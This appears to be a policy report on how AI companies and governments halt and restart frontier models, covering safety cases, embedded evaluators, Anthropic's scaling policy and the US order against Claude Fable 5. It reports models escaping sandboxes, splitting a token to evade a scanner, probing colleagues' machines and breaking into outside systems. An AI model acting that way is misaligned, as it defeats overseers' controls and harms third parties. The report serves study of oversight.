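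OpenAI's leaders later proposed that companies should have to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability level, and that the first test should focus on whether people can still monitor the model. They would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its own internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them, which means they have to take OpenAI's word for the figures.

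### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is meant to explain why a system as a whole is safe enough, which separate test results do not do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used them.

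The developer of the model that plans break-ins might claim that approved hospitals can use it for 90 days without causing a serious attack. The developer could support this with three smaller claims: only approved hospitals can reach the model, the filter blocks nearly all break-in plans, and monitoring stops an attacker before a plan is complete. It would need evidence for each claim and an explanation of why the three together are enough.

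A reviewer should look especially for single events that could defeat several safeguards. If the filter and monitoring each miss 10 per cent of attacks, only 1 per cent get past both when the failures are independent, but up to 10 per cent do when the same disguised requests evade both. A thief using a real hospital's account would defeat the access limit and might also look like a normal customer to the monitoring system.

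On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. The proposal covers training and leaves out deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. In outline, the developer would have to show that:

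- training does not reward the model for cheating, and the developer checks whether the model recognises tests;
- attackers, including versions of the model itself, have tried to break out of the training environment, and the developer has closed the gaps they found;
- live monitoring catches nearly all misbehaviour, and can alert someone on duty and pause the run;
- nobody, including the model, can alter the records of what its agents did.

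Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. OpenAI has introduced part of this. Raj reports that the company now requires all research work with agents to be linked to an approved safety case.

Most of these requirements would make sense for a deployed agent too. A hospital could ask for evidence that the agent cannot leave its permitted systems, that somebody is monitoring it, and that the logs are reliable. But everyone with a veto in OpenAI's proposal works for the company, so a regulator or judge would still need somebody independent to check the argument and the evidence behind it.

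### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers usually get brief access to a model shortly before its release. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could examine training data, logs and safeguards and talk to the staff who built them. They might also discover problems that appear only during training or internal use.

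Embedded evaluators could be particularly useful in an emergency. An outsider who arrives on the day of an alarm first has to negotiate access and learn how the company's systems work. An embedded evaluator may be able to say the same evening whether the new filter is running and whether the logs support the company's account. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors place examiners permanently inside the largest banks, and says that good evaluators need expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish.

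Critics doubt that the companies will provide all four. Limited access hampered an earlier investigation, in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit examined the Hugging Face attack. The team had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it considered far less reliable than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

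The companies also choose their evaluators and may do other business with them. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing significant commercial ties of this kind.

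In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people Reuters interviewed for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published in The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. The companies are legitimately concerned that an evaluator could take trade secrets to a rival, but evaluators may need those secrets to judge how dangerous a model is.

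Anthropic announced a fairly strong arrangement for outside evaluation on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their findings, and METR may publicly dispute the redactions without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

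OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares the arrangements at the two companies.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, over four months | Access only to agreed models and periods, and to staff approved by OpenAI |
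| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a second assessment still under discussion |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | How models work internally during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

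OpenAI's arrangements give evaluators far less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four projects but objects that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

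OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI cannot demand redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. However, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) notes that OpenAI can limit which supporting evidence becomes public, so other researchers may be unable to check how Apollo reached those conclusions.

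OpenAI's first assessments focus on models in training and internal use, so they would help only indirectly with a decision about a product that hospitals already use. METR's broader role at Anthropic looks more useful for that. These arrangements remain largely voluntary. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that California signed two laws in September that set up a framework for independent evaluations and audits. A regulator that wants to rely on an embedded evaluator should make sure the evaluator can answer its questions directly, without waiting for a public report.

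### Turning a promise into a condition

Developers often make promises too vague for anyone to show that they were broken. Anthropic, for example, promised in June to "quickly investigate, triage, and notify appropriate government counterparts" about significant jailbreaks. It did not say how quickly it would act, which jailbreaks counted as significant or whom it would notify. The company may do all of this well, but if it did not, an official could not easily prove it.

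A decision-maker can turn such an assurance into a condition for keeping a system in service by adding a measurable claim, a named tester, a date, access to evidence, an automatic consequence and an expiry. Suppose the developer of the model that plans break-ins writes, "We have greatly improved the filter and will keep a close eye on it." A regulator could replace this with the following terms.

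| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| Measurable claim | Testers draw 1,000 requests at random from variations on the reported wording, and no more than four produce a usable break-in plan. Four professional testers then search for five days and find no other method that works more than once in ten tries. |
| Named tester | AISI, which chooses its own staff for the test |
| Date | The regulator receives the written result by noon on 14 December |
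| Access to evidence | The model and filter as customers use them, the model without the filter, and 30 days of logs |
| Automatic consequence | If the filter fails or the result is late, the developer switches off code-writing for all customers within two hours, until a new test succeeds |
| Expiry | Permission ends on 28 February, or earlier if the developer changes the model or the filter |

The claim has two parts because the first part tests only the known technique. The regulator and the tester also have to agree before the test starts on what makes a plan usable, for example that a professional can use it to get into a test network. Otherwise the developer could dispute every failure afterwards.

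A late result counts as a failure so that the developer does not gain by delaying access. This could be unfair if AISI causes the delay, so the regulator might allow one short extension if AISI confirms that it received everything on time. Because the consequence is automatic, nobody has to call another meeting while the system keeps running. The developer needs a working switch for code-writing, and the tester should try it before the deadline.

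The expiry matters because the test covered one model and one filter against the attack techniques known in December, and attackers may have found new ones by March.

The same conditions can apply to a restart, except that the system stays out of service until it passes. Delay then costs the developer money, so the developer has a reason to provide the evidence quickly. But the tester may come under pressure to finish early, so the terms should set the number of tests and the days of searching in advance.

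## How AI companies halt and restart their own systems

When a company halts its own system, it also sets the conditions for the system's return, runs the tests and judges the results. Published safety policies could settle some of this in advance, but they mostly deal with whether to build or release the next model.

### What the safety policies cover

Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no provision for stopping a model already running. Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on them.

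Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current in mid-November. It is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks. Its commitments to delay depend on what competitors are doing:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
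| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make that argument for their own | To delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

"Deployment" could include a model already in service, but a promise to delay it more naturally means postponing a launch than withdrawing a model. In all other situations, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment", which allows the company to halt a model but does not require it to.

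The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve the decision.

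Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. These deadlines allow time for a review but are of little use to a manager who must decide the same day whether to withdraw a model. Anthropic's policy does not name anyone who may withdraw a model in an emergency or specify the evidence needed to bring it back.

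OpenAI's response targets for research work are closer to a halting rule, because they make a pause the default after the most serious alerts. But they apply only to training runs and internal tests, so they don't protect customers from a faulty product.

### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 2.2, from May 2025, still had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, and the current text has no such section.

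Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. In the policy, the company gives a more specific reason for dropping the promise. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone.

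The news site Transformer covered the change under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The condition about a significant lead is the easiest part to criticise, because a company in a close race never has such a lead and Anthropic decides for itself whether it has one. If every developer reasons this way, they may all continue even though each would prefer that they all stopped.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that a promise the company would break under pressure protects nobody, and that its risk reports at least make its reasoning public. Competition is a much stronger reason not to pause training than not to withdraw a deployed model. A company that stops training for a year may never catch up, but one that withdraws a faulty model for two weeks loses sales and some customers while its research continues. Competition therefore doesn't explain why the policy has no emergency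 procedure for withdrawing a model.

Events in November showed how little the policy requires even when Anthropic reaches its most important threshold. A model counts as "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. One way to reach the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. If models normally become nine times more advanced each year on Anthropic's combined measure of computing power and efficiency, at double speed they would become about 81 times (9 × 9) more advanced in a year.

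Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. The announcement came in an amendment to its S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the earlier one concerned only that model.

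Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of how its models behave, and outside review of its risk reports. But Anthropic has to delay a model only if one of the conditions about competitors also holds.

Outsiders can't easily check when Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR compared public and private versions of the company's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold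 had not been crossed by then. The measurement is too uncertain to show whether the true figure is below 2, so whoever interprets it effectively makes the decision.

The public can check even less. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Anthropic also admitted in its filing that it had noticed an earlier significant acceleration only after it happened, and a threshold gives little warning if the company learns late that it has crossed it.

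### OpenAI's halt of a model in internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes how the company halted a model that a limited number of employees were already using under monitoring. The model could work on its own for very long periods. Two months before the publication, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known proposition in geometry.

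In one internal test, the model took part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model was working in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should have blocked access to GitHub, but after about an hour it found a weakness in the sandbox and posted the result. Earlier models had given up at this barrier.

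OpenAI quickly closed the submission but could not withdraw the idea, because other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite the submission, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced in another company's test. This did no obvious damage.

In another task, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to fetch them from the evaluation's server. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a digital key. The model split the key into two disguised pieces and had its program join them only while running, so the scanner never received the whole key. The model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

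These incidents exposed a weakness in safeguards that approve or block one action at a time. Writing half of a disguised key to a file and joining two pieces of text may each look harmless. Only someone who follows the whole sequence can see that the model is evading a control.

OpenAI then paused all internal use of the model. It has not published the dates of the incidents or the halt, so outsiders can't calculate how long the model kept running after it first broke the rules. During the halt, the company made four changes:

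- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, because its models had become worse at this the longer they worked.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops, and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see what the model had done.

When the monitor raises an alarm, the employee using the model makes the final decision and can let the work continue after checking that the alarm was false. This avoids needless interruptions, but the employee judging the alarm also wants the task finished. An independent colleague would be a better judge when the alarm concerns an attempt to leave the sandbox.

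To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and the company judged all the missed ones low-severity. It didn't publish the number of tasks or the share of bad actions caught. The reruns also didn't exactly reproduce the original runs, because the model doesn't do the same thing every time.

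OpenAI's examples of low-severity actions are only partly reassuring. In one, the model tried without good reason to enter other employees' machines, and failed. In another, many of its processes had frozen, and it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. Only a timeout kept the command from running.

OpenAI restored limited internal access after the test. By 20 July the model had been back in use for several weeks without any serious circumvention of the safeguards. The company had been adjusting the monitoring to interrupt users less often, so the system in use was no longer exactly the one tested. OpenAI didn't name any outside organisation that had checked the restart.

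One day after this account appeared, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The agents had been taking a hacking test. In the July account, OpenAI did not say whether the new monitoring also covered such tests. A successful restart of one system may therefore reveal little about the company's other systems.

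### OpenAI's training pauses in August and September 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI mainly paused training and kept its products in service. According to Reuters, on 7 August the company paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet its strengthened security controls. On 18 August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

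OpenAI paused training again after a model reached the live internet in September through a mistake in the DNS settings. Reports date the escape to either 2 or 20 September, and the later date is almost certainly right. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), took 20 September from OpenAI's own report. Fortune wrote that the escape happened over a weekend, and 20 September was a Sunday, while 2 September was a Wednesday.

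OpenAI first stopped the affected training run. By 25 September it had announced a wider pause of "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use means letting it act through other software, so the pause must have covered some internal use as well as training. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to different incidents, in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer. Both concerns may have contributed.

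OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. An outsider cannot measure whether that condition was met. But the company restarted training on 1 October without live internet access, a restriction that an inspector could check. This also removes the specific route to harm, at least until somebody finds another gap in the isolation. A model that has to learn to use websites may learn less well from copies of them, so OpenAI will probably want to restore access at some point. The terms for restoring it will matter more than those for the October restart.

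On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI also stopped the planned release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company wanted to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. The delay took no tool away from customers, but OpenAI gave up the revenue from a finished product.

### Anthropic's pauses

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic announced that over the summer it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. It did so because its models had reached real computer systems in a series of tests. A testing partner had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet, although the instructions required web access to be off.

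NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* gives details from the share-sale filing of 26 October. Four models reached outside systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them, an early version, could not solve its task. It found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, collected more passwords, changed settings and opened a person's private data. Anthropic notified everyone affected and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight.

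Anthropic had already announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations, and it disclosed a fourth case in September. The filing therefore probably added details rather than new incidents, although NDTV calls these failures previously undisclosed. The length of the sessions matters because a person who checked on the tests every few hours could have stopped all of them early.

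Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that it had delayed the pre-training of a new model by more than a month. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The company wanted to better protect the model's weights and its intellectual property from theft. It warned investors that pauses like this could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, as Hindustan Times also reports.

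On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Models already on sale stayed in service. Anthropic also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that protect model weights better.

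This may be the same delay that Anthropic disclosed in October, since both involved pre-training and the protection of weights. The dates don't quite match, because the October filing described a delay of more than a month and the new delay began in November. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the November delay. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January, and that Anthropic had already found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

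Under the other measure announced on 30 November, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to develop later models. This gives staff time to find faults in the new model first. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

Suppose, as an invented example, that testers take 30 days on average to find a certain kind of fault, with the same chance of finding it each day. They would have a 37 per cent chance of finding it within 14 days, 86 per cent within 60 days and 95 per cent within 90 days. Fourteen days would be enough if testers usually found such faults in a week, so Anthropic could justify the 14-day figure by publishing how long its testers took to find past faults.

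### How the cases compare

The July case was the only full halt of a system already in use. The September pause probably affected some internal use, and the other cases involved training, tests or releases.

| Case | Trigger | Harm done or feared | Time from discovery to halt | Scope | Condition for restart | Outside check of restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Escape from a sandbox and evasion of a scanner | Unauthorised public post; worse acts feared | Not published | All internal use of one model | New safeguards pass a replay test | None named |
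| OpenAI, August (training) | Attack on Hugging Face | Break-in at another company | At most 29 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents | Training for deployment and some internal work | Stricter security controls | None named, though outsiders examined the attack |
| OpenAI, September (training) | Escape through DNS | Contact with the live internet; further escapes feared | Wider pause within 5 days | Training, tests and tool use of the most capable models | OpenAI's confidence in new safeguards | None named |
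| Anthropic, summer (training) | Models reached real systems in tests | Break-ins and access to private data | Not published | Outside hacking tests and higher-risk training | Not published | None named |
| Anthropic, autumn (training) | No incident, according to Amodei | Theft of weights feared | Does not apply | Pre-training of the next model | Anthropic's satisfaction with progress | None named |
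| Anthropic, November (release) | Safety work lagging behind development | Future harm from more capable models | Does not apply | General release of new advanced models | Not published in measurable form | None named |

The companies published far more about why they halted their systems than about what allowed them to restart them. OpenAI's replay test in July is the only restart condition in the table that resembles a test, and the company did not publish the pass mark.

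### Can the public trust a company to stop itself?

A company that follows only its own interest will halt its systems too rarely, because it bears only part of the harm. In the earlier example, a 14-day halt would cost $20m and prevent 80 per cent of a possible $2bn loss, so it would be worthwhile for society if the chance of that loss was above 1.25 per cent. Suppose the company bears $12m of the cost and its customers bear the rest, and that the company would bear a tenth of any losses from break-ins, through damages and lost business. The halt would then be worthwhile for the company only if the chance of harm was above 7.5 per cent, six times the threshold for society.

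Liability brings the two thresholds closer together. If courts made the company pay half of the losses, a halt would be in its interest whenever the chance of harm was above 1.5 per cent. Competition moves the thresholds further apart. When a customer switches to a rival during a halt, the company loses the sale, but society loses much less because the rival gains it.

Anthropic could afford the sales it would lose in a short shutdown. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports revenue of $16.8bn for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, switching off everything it sells for 14 days would lose the company about $2.6bn, roughly 2 per cent of the $131bn it had on hand. The longer-term pressure not to halt is probably greater. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800bn on computing power, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its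 own research, which gives its executives a reason not to slow that research down.

Shareholders can also show displeasure directly. Anthropic's market value reached $2tn on its first day of trading and had settled at around $1.3tn by the end of November. Its managers announced the November pauses when bad news could therefore be especially costly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to balance such pressures, but thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

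The companies did stop, however, and made real sacrifices to do so. OpenAI held back a finished model in September, and Amodei described Anthropic's delays as costly. A company that only wanted to look careful could have done something easier, such as publishing new principles. Anthropic also introduced the waiting period and postponed training without waiting for its rivals to do the same. This partly contradicts thezvi, who concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down without the rest of the industry.

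However, some of these halts also served the companies' own interests. Anthropic delayed pre-training to protect its weights and trade secrets from theft. A halt that protected outsiders without such a benefit to the company would be better evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack are better evidence in that respect, though by then the company faced a public scandal.

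Concern for its reputation can push a company to fix a fault only if other people know about the fault or are likely to discover it. Companies may also keep incidents quiet for months. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, and that Google did not announce this until 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Nobody can count the dangerous faults that companies noticed, left in place and never reported, so the published halts may give too favourable a picture of how companies respond to danger.

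Statements in a share-sale filing deserve more trust than those in a blog post, because investors can sue over false or misleading ones. This gives a company a reason to disclose a pause that has already happened, though it doesn't oblige the company to pause. In October, Anthropic warned in its filing that it might fail to notice a significant acceleration in time. A week later, it added in a revised version that this had already happened. Lawyers and regulators often press for such corrections, an advantage over a voluntary safety report.

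Amodei has written that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable" but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise depends on what the company's leaders believe, and outsiders cannot tell when those beliefs should have changed. A promise to withdraw a model if a named tester breaks its filter in a specified way would be much narrower, but an outsider could enforce it.

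None of the halts in the table took a working product away from paying customers. OpenAI did withdraw such a product when it rolled back GPT-4o in 2025, but it could replace the faulty version with the previous one within about a day. It is still unknown how a developer would act if hospitals depended on a dangerous model and no earlier version could replace it.

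## Orders by governments and regulators

A government can halt a system that its developer considers safe. The United States did so in June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and both models returned to service within three weeks. The order is the clearest example so far of a state halting a widely used AI model because of predicted harm, although the government has published almost none of its evidence.

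### From release to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, it had told the government about its plans several times and heard no objection. A person close to Anthropic also said in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

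Amazon's researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the finding reached the government almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another subject. They urged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's rivals. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

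The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and provided no details. David Sacks, a White House adviser, later wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that he refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). These accounts could all be true if the morning's talks were about the fault and nobody called it a national security threat until 1 p.m.

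The written order came at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the deadline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Willison used a script to query Fable 5 about once a minute, and the model stopped responding to him at 9:59 p.m., according to his blog post *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), which has the same title as Anthropic's announcement.

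The shutdown therefore came nine hours after the 1 p.m. call. In the meantime, anyone who already knew the technique could have used it. Either the danger was less urgent than the 90-minute deadline suggests, or the government had no quick way to act on it.

### Two accounts of how serious the jailbreak was

Rozenshtein reports that Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that the government would never have issued the order if the company had fixed the fault or paused access. Nolan also relays a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. Actual use by such a group would have been much stronger evidence than a laboratory finding, but Semafor could not establish what the suspicion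 was based on, and Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as narrow and the software flaws it revealed as minor and already known. The company said it had received only verbal evidence from the government and knew of no harmful result. It later said that the technique had unlocked only requests that its classifiers block as a safety margin, and nothing dangerous. Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, an independent expert who runs the security company Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

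The published evidence about this technique favours Anthropic. If older models could reproduce the only attack demonstration, as the company says, the technique would score low on capability gain, one of Anthropic's four criteria for grading jailbreaks. But the small gap in Fable 5's safeguards may have worried officials because a larger one might expose abilities that no other public model had. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the level that Mythos had set. Tests of what the small gap exposed do not address that concern, though officials have not published any evidence that a larger gap existed.

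The jailbreak also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations. Herrera and Nolan describe an older dispute that explains this better. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. They cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

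Some critics suspected the order was retaliation. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection. The order probably had several causes, which makes it harder to say what Anthropic needed to fix.

### The return in two stages

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day after the order, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported on 24 June that both models were still offline, so some accounts are wrong to date Fable 5's return to 18 June.

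Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it without a licence to organisations named in an annex to his letter and to their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had much stronger safeguards. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the government's main concern was who used the models, because the government could check a list of American organisations that defend critical infrastructure but not the users of a public chatbot.

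Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he attributed the decision to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. In export law, diversion means that a product reaches a user, or is put to a use, that the government wants to prevent.

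Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that Lutnick's letter also recorded Anthropic's commitments to work diligently with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

The threat to halt the models again gives Anthropic a strong reason to cooperate. But it is unclear exactly when a company has stopped working "diligently", so the commitment leaves almost everything to the secretary's judgement. A more useful condition would have specified the test the new safeguards had to pass and who would repeat it when the model changed. Axios noted after the first letter that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the original concerns.

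### What outsiders tested and what users lost

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards of Fable 5. This is the most independent check in the case, but the public learned of CAISI's favourable verdict from Anthropic. Anthropic also supplied the comparison with older models and the figure that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique over 99 per cent of the time.

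CAISI's role is unclear. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had made that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought highly even of the original safeguards. The researchers may have formed that view only after the order, or they may have thought the safeguards were strong overall but had one gap serious enough to justify a halt. Publishing a dated summary of the tests would settle the question without revealing the technique.

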